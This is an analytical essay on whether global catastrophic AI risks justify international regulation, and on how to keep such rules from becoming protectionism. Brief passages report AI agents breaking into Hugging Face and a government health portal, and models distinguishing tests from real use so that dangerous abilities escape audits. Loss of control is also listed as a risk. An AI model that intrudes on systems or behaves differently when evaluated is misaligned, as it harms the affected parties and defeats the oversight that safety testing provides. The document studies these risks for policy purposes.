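# Global catastrophic risk as a reason for international AI regulation, and how to keep safety rules from becoming protectionism

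## Background: global risks, rules across borders and protectionism

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm to people across the world, up to human extinction. Pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts are the usual examples. Many researchers and a growing number of governments add artificial intelligence, because a capable system could help someone make a biological weapon, attack infrastructure in many countries at once, or escape its operators' control. The main argument for regulating AI across borders is that such harm would affect people everywhere, whichever country the system came from. Governments can also use this argument to shut out foreign competitors. Partly for that reason, many proposals would limit international rules to truly global risks and leave the rest to national law.

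### Size and reach

In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. An event that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars qualifies, even if some region escapes it. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars' worth of damage does not. They left the thousandfold range in between vague. Covid-19 is above the upper mark, since the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone.

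The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold, as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A drafter can compare an estimate of deaths or losses with the 2008 threshold, but applying the Act's definition requires someone to judge what would set civilisation back.

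To justify a rule that binds foreigners, a harm must be very large and must also spread across borders. The Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed well over 10 million people, all of them within one state, so it was catastrophic but not global in this sense.

In AI, the concern centres on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. This group changes with every release, so legislators often approximate it with a compute threshold, applying a rule only to models trained with more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models. Nobody can recall the copies, and they spread easily. According to the Trivium China Podcast, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, are now based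 on Chinese models.

### Three legal forms

A hypothetical rule, called the sample rule here, can illustrate the forms that international regulation takes. Under this rule, no one may release or import an AI model above a stated threshold until an audited test shows that the model does not give serious help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks.

States could put the sample rule into a treaty. The obvious precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A treaty creates duties between states and can set up an inspectorate, but it binds only the states that join.

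Countries could instead agree on a shared standard, such as a common test or threshold, and each write it into national law. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues for this approach. It proposes a common list of extreme risks, a compute threshold of about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, testing before deployment, and a window of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents. It says that civil aviation and disease surveillance also began with narrow, practical steps and then expanded. The commentary concedes that existing national instruments are often incompatible. A country could also ignore a voluntary standard without breaking any commitment.

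A government can also act alone by applying a national law to foreign firms. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a foreign developer must comply or give up its European customers. Some laws go further and govern dealings between two foreign countries. UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*, summarising a South China Morning Post report, describes a bill in the US Congress that could require the Dutch company ASML to stop supplying and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. Acting alone is the quickest way to regulate abroad, but it also needs the most justification, because the people affected have no say in the law. Dutch and Chinese voters, for example, have no say in this bill.

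### Protectionism and denial

Regulatory protectionism means using a rule with a public purpose to give domestic firms an advantage over foreign ones beyond what that purpose requires. West Germany, for example, once barred fruit liqueurs with less than 25% alcohol, which kept out a French blackcurrant liqueur of 15 to 20%. The German government defended the minimum partly on health grounds, arguing that weak drinks accustom people to alcohol more easily than strong ones. The European Court of Justice rejected this defence in its 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* judgment. It reasoned that Germans could already buy many weak drinks, that the liqueur's strength could be shown on its label, and that the minimum's main practical effect was to exclude other countries' products.

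The definition depends on the words "beyond what that purpose needs". A safety rule may cost foreign firms a great deal without being protectionist, if no milder rule would have kept people safe.

Technology denial means withholding a technology from foreigners, whether for security or for commercial advantage. The US limits on chip sales to China are the main example. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, and that the US Commerce Department has added restrictions on their use of advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Security and commercial advantage are hard to separate in that argument, but the limits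 count as technology denial under either motive.

Protectionism shuts out foreign sellers to benefit their domestic rivals, whereas denial shuts out foreign buyers and may cost domestic firms, such as Nvidia in the United States, some sales. An international AI regime could be used for either purpose. A test that only domestic laboratories can pass cheaply would shelter them from foreign competition at home. A ban on training above some threshold, with exceptions for countries already above it, would keep all other countries below it. This second possibility matters most to countries without frontier laboratories. GCSP notes that India and many countries of the Global South judge proposals for AI governance by who will have access to frontier models and on what conditions.

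### The argument for narrow international rules

The case for regulating AI internationally, but only within limits, has three steps:

1. Some harms from AI would cross every border.
2. National rules on their own are therefore not enough to prevent them.
3. The licence to regulate what happens abroad extends only to those harms.

There is already some evidence of AI systems doing small-scale damage at a distance. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither incident was close in scale to 10 million deaths, but in the Australian case a government was dealing with the conduct of a system built by a foreign company. The claim that AI could do harm on a global scale rests on forecasts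 of what more capable systems will do, so people who doubt those forecasts will reject the first step of the argument for international regulation.

National rules fall short because a state cannot inspect a laboratory abroad or recall a foreign open-weight model, and because a developer that saves money on safety leaves much of the possible harm to people in other countries. Very few countries host frontier laboratories, so a handful of national laws would be enough if all those countries passed them and kept them in force, but getting them to do so is itself a problem of international agreement.

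The case for limiting international rules to global catastrophic risks depends on a third premise, that regulating abroad has drawbacks. Without it, someone could accept that certain harms cross every border and that national law cannot stop them, and still want a world regulator for everything from bioweapons to how politely chatbots speak. People bound by a foreign rule had no part in making it. Countries differ, often for decent reasons, about speech, privacy and acceptable risk. Each further harm the rules cover also gives governments another way to favor domestic firms under the guise of safety. Preventing a catastrophe that would reach everybody can outweigh these drawbacks, but a harm that one country can deal with at home gives outsiders no comparable reason to regulate it.

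One objection to limiting international rules to catastrophic risks is that lesser harms cross borders too. Fraudsters already operate internationally, and such rules would not help their victims. A defender of narrow scope can answer that police and regulators have ordinary ways of cooperating on fraud that do not involve inspecting foreign laboratories. This version of the argument limits the most intrusive powers to the gravest harms and leaves room for lighter cooperation on the rest.

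### An early statement: OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published two months after the release of GPT-4, contains a version of this position. The company's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used "superintelligence" to mean future systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence. They proposed that the leading developers coordinate, either in a joint project set up by major governments or under an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year. They also expected the world to need "something like an IAEA", an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. It would oversee any effort above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Companies would begin by adopting parts of the regime voluntarily,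 and individual countries could then put it into law.

The three authors proposed two limits on the agency's scope. It should focus on existential risk and leave to individual countries matters "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". Companies and open-source projects should also remain free to build models below a significant capability threshold without licences or audits. The authors wanted to respect national choice and keep attention on the most powerful systems, and did not cite protectionism as a concern.

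Read literally, the mandate is narrower than global catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic that killed 10 million people would count as a global catastrophe by the 2008 yardstick, but humanity would survive it, and an agency restricted to existential risk might have no authority over the model that helped to cause it. OpenAI also had something to gain from the exemption for weaker systems. It judged the risks of "today's systems", which included its own products, to be comparable to those of other internet technologies. But the exemption also spared smaller competitors and open-source developers the cost of compliance, which a company trying to entrench itself would be unlikely to propose.

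The idea of a short list has lasted, though its contents vary. The Strategic Foresight Group, whose 2026 report is the basis of the GCSP commentary, wants thresholds used only to prevent four risks: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control over autonomous systems. The commentary presents all four as undisputed but then calls loss of control the most debated. Persuasion is also an awkward entry, because a rule against manipulative AI comes close to a rule about what an AI may say, which OpenAI wanted to leave to each country.

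### Late 2026

The question has become pressing because AI laboratories themselves are now calling for restraint, and their rivals do not believe them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September for slowing work at the frontier. He has since written a second essay on what AI legislation should contain, according to *AI #197* by the newsletter writer thezvi. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, argued on the Trivium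 China Podcast that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and rejects only the premise that China's own progress is the problem. If she is right, Beijing might accept a rule that both sides could see as aimed at the risk itself, but would be very unlikely to accept one that looks designed to hold China back.

The two governments are nevertheless talking. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that they had held a first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost clause for clause except in the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super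 Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name does not limit the talks to the far-off systems OpenAI wrote about in 2023.

In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described the aims as sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not show who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi then met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions. No written statement from the summit includes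 this understanding, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN, gives 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue itself.

None of this amounts to regulation yet. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital might qualify. A duty to warn can sensibly cover much more than a power to forbid, including incidents like this one that fall far short of a global catastrophe, because a warning is most useful while the damage is still small.

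The setting of the talks is less reassuring, because Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in the forum that also handles tariffs. The tariff truce between the two countries is due to expire in January, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026), and the two governments could easily end up trading concessions on AI safety for concessions on tariffs. China also does not regard the bilateral dialogue as a substitute for wider rules. When a reporter asked whether it would be a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

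## Deciding whether a risk needs international rules

A risk can be large and cross borders and still not need international rules. Countries deal with many such risks through their own laws, or by agreement with one neighbour. Four questions, asked in this order, help to tell when that will be enough:

1. Does the harm land abroad?
2. Can the affected state protect its own people by regulating at home?
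3. Would a strict state lose firms to a lax one, or feel pressure to relax its own rules?
4. Does the least careful country set the level of safety for everyone?

National law is enough if the harm stays in the country that causes it or if the affected state can keep it out. Otherwise, states have a reason to cooperate. Whether they need a common minimum standard depends on how easily firms and governments can undercut one another. The more damage one careless state can do, the more states must join.

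### Harm abroad and protection at home

Documents on AI governance often assume that the risks cross borders. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes frontier risks as having technical, societal and cross-border dimensions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, calls AI a technology that "does not respect borders". The technology does cross borders, but the test concerns the harm. A hiring program built abroad that unfairly rejects older applicants does cause harm across a border. But the government of the country where it is used can forbid employers to use it, so the case for international rules fails on the second question.

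A pathogen designed with a model's help is a harder case. Suppose a country adopts the sample rule and bars every model that fails the audited test. An attacker in a second country can still download an open-weight model made in a third, and ordinary travellers can bring the disease in. The import ban protects the country only against attackers inside its borders. The country has other defences, such as disease surveillance and vaccine stocks. New Zealand largely kept Covid-19 out for almost two years by closing its border, but few countries could do the same, and the closure was expensive even for an island. The second question is therefore one of degree, and a drafter should ask how much of the harm would remain after the best domestic defence the country could afford.

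Even when a country cannot protect itself alone, an agreement between two governments may be enough. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The United States could not regulate a smelter in Canada, so the two countries went to arbitration, and the tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and control the fumes. They did not need a global regulator because the fumes came from a single smelter and harmed only one other country.

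### What a state leaves out of its sums

A cross-border externality is harm to people in other countries that the state or firm causing it does not pay for. Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs 2 billion dollars and lowers the chance of a 10-trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected saving to the world is 0.001 × 10 trillion, or 10 billion dollars. But if a government's country would bear 10% of the loss, and the government counts only that share, it expects to save 1 billion dollars at a cost of 2 billion. It therefore rejects the precaution, and the world loses an expected net gain of 8 billion dollars.

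More generally, a state acts alone if

share of the loss × reduction in probability × size of the loss > cost of the precaution.

With these figures, a state gains from acting alone only if it bears more than 20% of the losses. A state that bears 25% would pay 2 billion to avoid 2.5 billion in losses of its own, and would also protect every other state. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and China about a sixth, so if losses followed output, the United States would be above the threshold and China a little below it. The externality alone is therefore a weak reason to bind the largest powers, but it explains much better why middle-sized states do too little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this incentive to free-ride as one of the things that undermine collective investment in safety. Even for middle-sized states, a universal treaty may be unnecessary, since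 two countries bearing 10% and 15% could split the cost and both gain.

Under the same formula, the externality argument gets weaker as the catastrophe gets bigger, which is a problem for anyone who argues from extinction. If the loss rises to 100 trillion dollars, the share needed falls to 2%, and many more governments have enough reason to act on their own. Externalities therefore can't explain why a state neglects a risk that would destroy it along with everyone else. Its leaders may instead doubt the probability, think only as far as the next election, or fear a competitor.

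The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the loss would be 10 trillion dollars and the precaution cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it saves the world an expected 1 billion dollars, which is less than it costs. The precaution is worth its cost to the world if it cuts the risk by more than 0.02 points, but to the state with a 10% share only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.2 points. Between those two values, an agreement can secure a precaution that the state would not take alone. Anyone who defends the sample rule on this ground should explain why its effect falls in that range.

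### What a race changes

Two large powers that would each take a precaution on their own may both stop taking it when they compete. Suppose each would bear 25% of the loss from a catastrophe, and each can pay 2 billion dollars for a precaution that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If only one of them takes the precaution, it also loses 1 billion dollars of business to the other. The table gives one power's net gain in billions of dollars.

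| | Rival takes the precaution | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| State takes the precaution | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| State does not | +3.5 | 0 |

The state is half a billion dollars better off without the precaution, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so neither takes the precaution and both end at zero, when each could have had 3 billion. If no business were at stake, each would take the precaution regardless of the other, but the prospect of losing more than half a billion dollars of business to the rival is enough to change that. This competition is a reason to bind the largest powers, which the externality alone was not, because each gains from a restriction on itself as long as the other accepts the same one.

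*To regulate or not* (2019) contains an early formal model of such a race. Each player either follows safety precautions throughout or ignores them throughout, and those who ignore them gain a first-mover advantage in the race for supremacy. In any round there is some chance that an unsafe player is found out and earns nothing, which represents a simple form of regulation. The deterrent in this model depends on detection, and a government is much less likely to discover what happens in a rival country's laboratory than in one of its own. An agreement to end a race therefore needs some way to check compliance, because a promise to be careful would not change either side's payoffs.

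Firms can also weaken a strict rule through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity to the country with the weakest rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, warns in UNU's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may take their work elsewhere, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. Relocation also reduces the benefit of the rule. If half the dangerous work moves abroad, the precaution in the example removes half as much risk, and the saving to a state with a 25% share falls to 1.25 billion dollars, which is less than the cost. Governments may respond by copying the lax country. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) proposes, for later work, a model that treats regulatory blocs as loosely connected islands, where developers migrate to rules they like and regulators imitate the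 more successful islands. Marwala gives no count of relocated laboratories. The mechanism is plausible, but its strength in AI remains to be measured.

### The regulatory game in Lancieri and colleagues

*AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, gives a fuller account of how national governments and technology companies can respond to each other, modeled as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct within its borders that it thinks harms its citizens. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with laxer rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original country. If they evade the rule, the government either tolerates it or extends its law to conduct abroad.

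Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as an example of evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on copyright law's fair-use defence, and offered the service to Europeans as well. They cite the American CLOUD Act of 2018 as an example of the third step. A court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, and Congress responded by requiring US-based companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they keep it. Digital services are easy to relocate because there is little for customs officers to seize. Lancieri and colleagues nevertheless think that evasion is fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to pursue them.

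If each government looks only at its own jurisdiction, the game can end in no regulation, compliance, a mixture of compliance and evasion, or companies leaving. Competition between governments adds two moves. Companies that relocate can share their savings with the country that receives them. Ireland, for example, gained jobs and exports while other EU members bore much of the cost of its low taxes and light rules. Governments can also write rules that hinder imports and favour local industry. The game then has four possible outcomes, depending on how far countries' preferences differ and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

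| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and countries tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Divergence is costly, and governments can bridge their differences | Coordination of antitrust policy |
| Unilateral imposition, or "Brussels effect" | Companies adopt one large market's strict rule everywhere, and other countries do not object | Apple's move to USB-C chargers |
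| Fragmentation | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost in scale | Laws on content moderation |

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, probably among allies. They doubt the EU will manage to export its AI Act. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also concludes that the Act's influence abroad does not fit the Brussels effect well. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. In a shorter account of their model, Lancieri and colleagues treat the order as an invitation to companies to move to the United States. They also say their forecast could prove wrong if there is a growing international consensus that AI threatens humanity and justifies safeguards like those on nuclear weapons.

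The model is a list of moves and end points, illustrated with cases. It has no estimated payoffs, so a drafter cannot use it to estimate how many developers would leave a country that adopted the sample rule. Its AI examples also show companies withdrawing from a market more often than relocating, as when Apple and Meta kept some of their latest models out of Europe. In the model, governments regulate to protect their own citizens, so it supports the argument about relocation but does not show that harm spreads from one country to another.

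Its third step still matters to a drafter, because extending national law abroad, as the EU has done with its AI Act, is an alternative to a treaty. But a government has little power over a foreign developer that publishes open weights and needs no customers in its market, and almost none over a foreign military laboratory.

### The least careful country

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island on which each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. If the sea gets over the lowest stretch, everyone is flooded, so extra height anywhere else is wasted. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and smallpox came close to being one. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and until then a traveller could carry the disease from there back into countries that had eliminated it decades earlier.

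Only some AI risks have this structure. Suppose five countries each have one laboratory whose model could help make a biological weapon. If four laboratories install good safeguards, an attacker can use the fifth laboratory's model, and the danger may hardly fall. By contrast, if each laboratory has a 0.1% chance each year of accidentally losing control of a system, and four of them eliminate that chance, the total falls from about 0.5% to 0.1%. A partial agreement would be well worth having against accidents of this kind, but much less so against a determined attacker.

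"Least careful" has to mean least careful among those with a sufficiently capable model. Few actors have one now, but the number grows as training becomes cheaper and as open-weight or stolen models spread. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the effectiveness of cooperation depends on participation, implementation, and whether it covers the actors and activities that create the hazard. An agreement against misuse that leaves out one capable country may place its full burden on the members while doing little more than delaying the harm. The delay can be useful if they use it to work on vaccines or repair software, but they should know that it may be most of what they gain.

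States also have to ask why the weakest country is weak. If it lacks inspectors or secure data centres, the others can pay for them, much as richer countries helped to fund vaccination against smallpox. If it is lax in order to attract business, assistance will change little. Other states may then need to apply pressure, for instance by certifying countries and restricting trade with those that fail.

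### A duty under the right to life

The argument so far gives states an interest in regulating AI, and Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states are also legally obliged to do so. They start from the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. It holds that where harm could be serious and irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone prevention. They combine this with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that, since AI might cause human extinction, states must act to reduce that risk even though nobody knows its probability. They accept that most experts who warn of the risk do not claim the probability is high.

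The first premise is contested, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact contours. In its 1998 ruling on hormone-treated beef, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become a principle of general international law. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found only a trend towards making it customary law. A state that does not want to regulate AI can therefore cite respectable legal authority for denying that the principle binds it.

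Jurisdiction is another difficulty. The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that its obligations under the treaty stop at its borders. That limit may not matter much for an extinction risk, because Americans would die too and their government owes them protection. It matters more for a catastrophe whose victims are mostly abroad, because people in a country without a frontier laboratory would have little chance of enforcing the duty to protect life against a state that has one.

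The right to life also does not help to set the scope of a rule. It protects against a single wrongful death as well as against ten million, so it cannot separate the risks that need international rules from those that a country can handle alone. It does not determine which measure to adopt either, since a government could claim to meet the duty with a reporting law, the sample rule or a ban on training. A duty to control dangerous activity on its own territory does not entitle a government to exclude foreign models from its market. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing initiatives dealt with separate issues such as privacy and consumer safety and left extinction aside. Some of that gap has begun to close. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an EU code of practice under which developers of the most advanced models assess and mitigate risks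 and report serious incidents. The legal argument is most useful as a reply to a government that says it may wait for proof. The four questions are still needed to decide how much to do and with whom.

### Sovereignty, delay and shared mistakes

International rules take decisions away from voters and reduce the number of approaches that countries can try. Lancieri and colleagues' multiple local regimes are attractive here because countries with different preferences can each have the law they want. A common minimum need not remove all of this variety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that states can coordinate without identical regulation, as long as they attend to the gaps between their rules. Under the sample rule, countries could agree on what a model must not help anyone do, and each government could decide whether a ministry, a court or a licensed auditor verifies the result.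 This flexibility does not answer an objection to the minimum itself. The case for the minimum has to rest on harm to others, which is why the first two questions come first.

The objection that international rules are slow is harder to answer. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, even though the EU is a single bloc with a working legislature. ChatGPT appeared during that time and changed what legislators thought they were regulating. Lancieri and colleagues call harmonisation "politically difficult and often slow", especially where national security is involved, and UNU notes that a safety protocol adopted by one major laboratory can influence development sooner than a treaty that takes years to negotiate.

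An international rule may be mistaken as well as slow, and its mistakes affect every member. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The sample rule, for example, relies on an audited test before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities may go undetected. If every country relied on the same flawed test, they would all approve the same dangerous model, and no country would be using a different method that might catch it.

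The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a partial precedent. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without ratifying a new treaty. An AI agreement could likewise define the forbidden result in its text and let a technical body revise the test. It could also require two independent testing methods, at some extra cost. Neither measure would shorten the first negotiation. If the danger is only a few years away, the handful of countries with frontier laboratories would have to reach an arrangement first, with a wider treaty later.

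### Thierer's doubts about global control

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, rejects a worldwide regulatory authority as "unwise and unlikely to work". He wrote the study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He thinks many nations would never agree to give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing, which also makes bans and pauses futile. He also argues that requiring developers to prove their systems harmless before release would mean lost products, higher prices and fewer chances to learn by trial and error, and could deprive people of technologies that reduce other risks. He adds that a safety regime might create hostilities between nations, and cites one prominent proposal for governments to consider air strikes on data centres.

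He instead proposes continuous communication among governments and developers, together with "soft law" (informal norms and agreements without legal force). Meanwhile, he thinks the United States should make sure it matches its adversaries' capabilities. But he accepts that international agreements can help against some malicious uses and that a few applications may call for precaution.

His point about adversaries describes the race in the table above. No state holds back while its rival carries on, but each may do so if it can see the other holding back too. His argument is strong against one-sided restraint and against promises that nobody can check. It applies most strongly to bans. The sample rule would still let a state build a model as capable as its rival's, if the released version passed the test. A government that wanted the dangerous ability for its own military could keep a model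 with that ability unreleased, which makes the rule easier to accept but less protective.

The evidence on soft law is not encouraging so far. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found AI companies fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They also find few external assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Voluntary norms may work when everybody benefits from following them, as with a common technical format. But in the race example, each side gains half a billion dollars by defecting, and communication alone does not remove that gain.

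Thierer's better argument is that precaution has costs, and supporters of international rules should count them. The worked example assumed a total cost of 2 billion dollars. If the precaution also delayed medicines or other benefits worth 9 billion dollars, the world would lose by adopting it, and an international agreement would only spread the loss among countries.

### Frazier's case for research first

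Unlike Thierer, who wants less control, the law professor Kevin Frazier wants governments to have better knowledge before they exercise it. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) proposes a cycle in which research identifies the risks, regulators act on the findings, and regulation then funds research into what remains unknown. He takes the idea from car safety. American insurers and regulators use accident reports to design crash tests, publish the results and update the standards, so the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

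Frazier thinks an international body should do the research on AI, because single countries lack the money, expertise and independence. The body could pool data, computing power and staff. As a model, he prefers the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses existing science at regular intervals and needs far fewer resources than CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN brings scientists together at one site, but he thinks it grew out of historical conditions that AI does not share.

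Something close to Frazier's panel now exists. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. The United Nations also has its own scientific panel. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it covers the first part of Frazier's cycle and leaves the second to governments.

Car safety is also a poor guide to rare disasters. Crashes happen every day, and each one adds to the data without threatening society. Frazier says that research on cars should ideally have come before the Model T, and he wants AI research to anticipate harm. But forecasts of an event that may happen only once can't be checked against earlier accidents, and regulators who wait for that kind of evidence may act too late.

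Research also cannot make a state value harm to foreigners, so it leaves the incentives unchanged. A government that learned the exact figures in the externality example would still weigh 1 billion dollars against 2 billion and decline. But better evidence can persuade a state that wrongly thought the risk was negligible, and the panel's findings could supply the consensus that Lancieri and colleagues regard as a condition for harmonisation.

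Rivalry can affect joint research too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists four worries a government might have: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other strategic technologies, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm. These worries apply to some subjects more than others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where cooperation would benefit all sides. No one could enforce the sample rule without all three, so governments could begin Frazier's research while they negotiate. They would have to be careful with the biological tests, because a detailed list of the information a dangerous model contains could help an attacker.

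## Sorting AI risks into global and national ones

Three of the AI risks that governments discuss could plausibly cause severe harm worldwide: biological weapons, the largest cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. Catastrophes of all three kinds are still forecasts. Biased decisions and invasions of privacy have already hurt many people, but national law can deal with most of that harm. The table applies the earlier questions about reach and self-defence, adds the size of the harm, and separates what has happened from what researchers expect.

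| Risk | Where harm can land | Possible size | Can the affected state defend itself? | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Wherever carriers travel | Millions of deaths, up to extinction in the worst forecasts | Partly, with surveillance and vaccines | Shown: natural pandemics. Forecast: AI's contribution | Global |
| Chemical weapons | Near the attack | Up to thousands of deaths | Largely, with policing and control of ingredients | Shown: attacks without AI. Forecast: AI's contribution | Mostly national |
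| Cyberattack | Any connected system | Billions of dollars so far | Partly, with repairs and backups | Shown: small break-ins by AI agents. Forecast: catastrophe | Global for the largest attacks |
| Loss of control | Any connected system, at worst everyone | Up to extinction | Hardly, in the worst case | Shown: minor unintended actions. Forecast: catastrophe | Global, if the forecast is sound |
| Mass manipulation | Any country the messages reach | Unclear | Partly, with election and platform law | Shown: persuasion in experiments. Forecast: large political effects | Light cooperation |
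| Biased decisions | Where an organisation uses the system | Grave for individuals | Yes | Shown | National |
| Privacy | Where the people concerned live | Many people, rarely lethal | Mostly, less so against firms abroad | Shown | National, with cooperation |
| Job loss | Also in countries that export services | Possibly large, and slow | Partly, with taxes, benefits and retraining | Disputed | National, with aid |

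### Biological and chemical weapons

Policy documents usually list chemical and biological weapons together, but the two differ in reach. When the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, it killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, all in one city. An infectious agent can spread around the world. Chemical attacks alone would therefore not justify a global AI regime, and the argument for one depends on biological weapons. Drafters can still have models tested for both risks, since one audit can cover them.

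Past pandemics show how much harm a pathogen can do, but not how much AI adds to the danger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public experiment on AI's contribution in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use frontier models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

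Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence, so the trial found no significant effect on its main measure. Other results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

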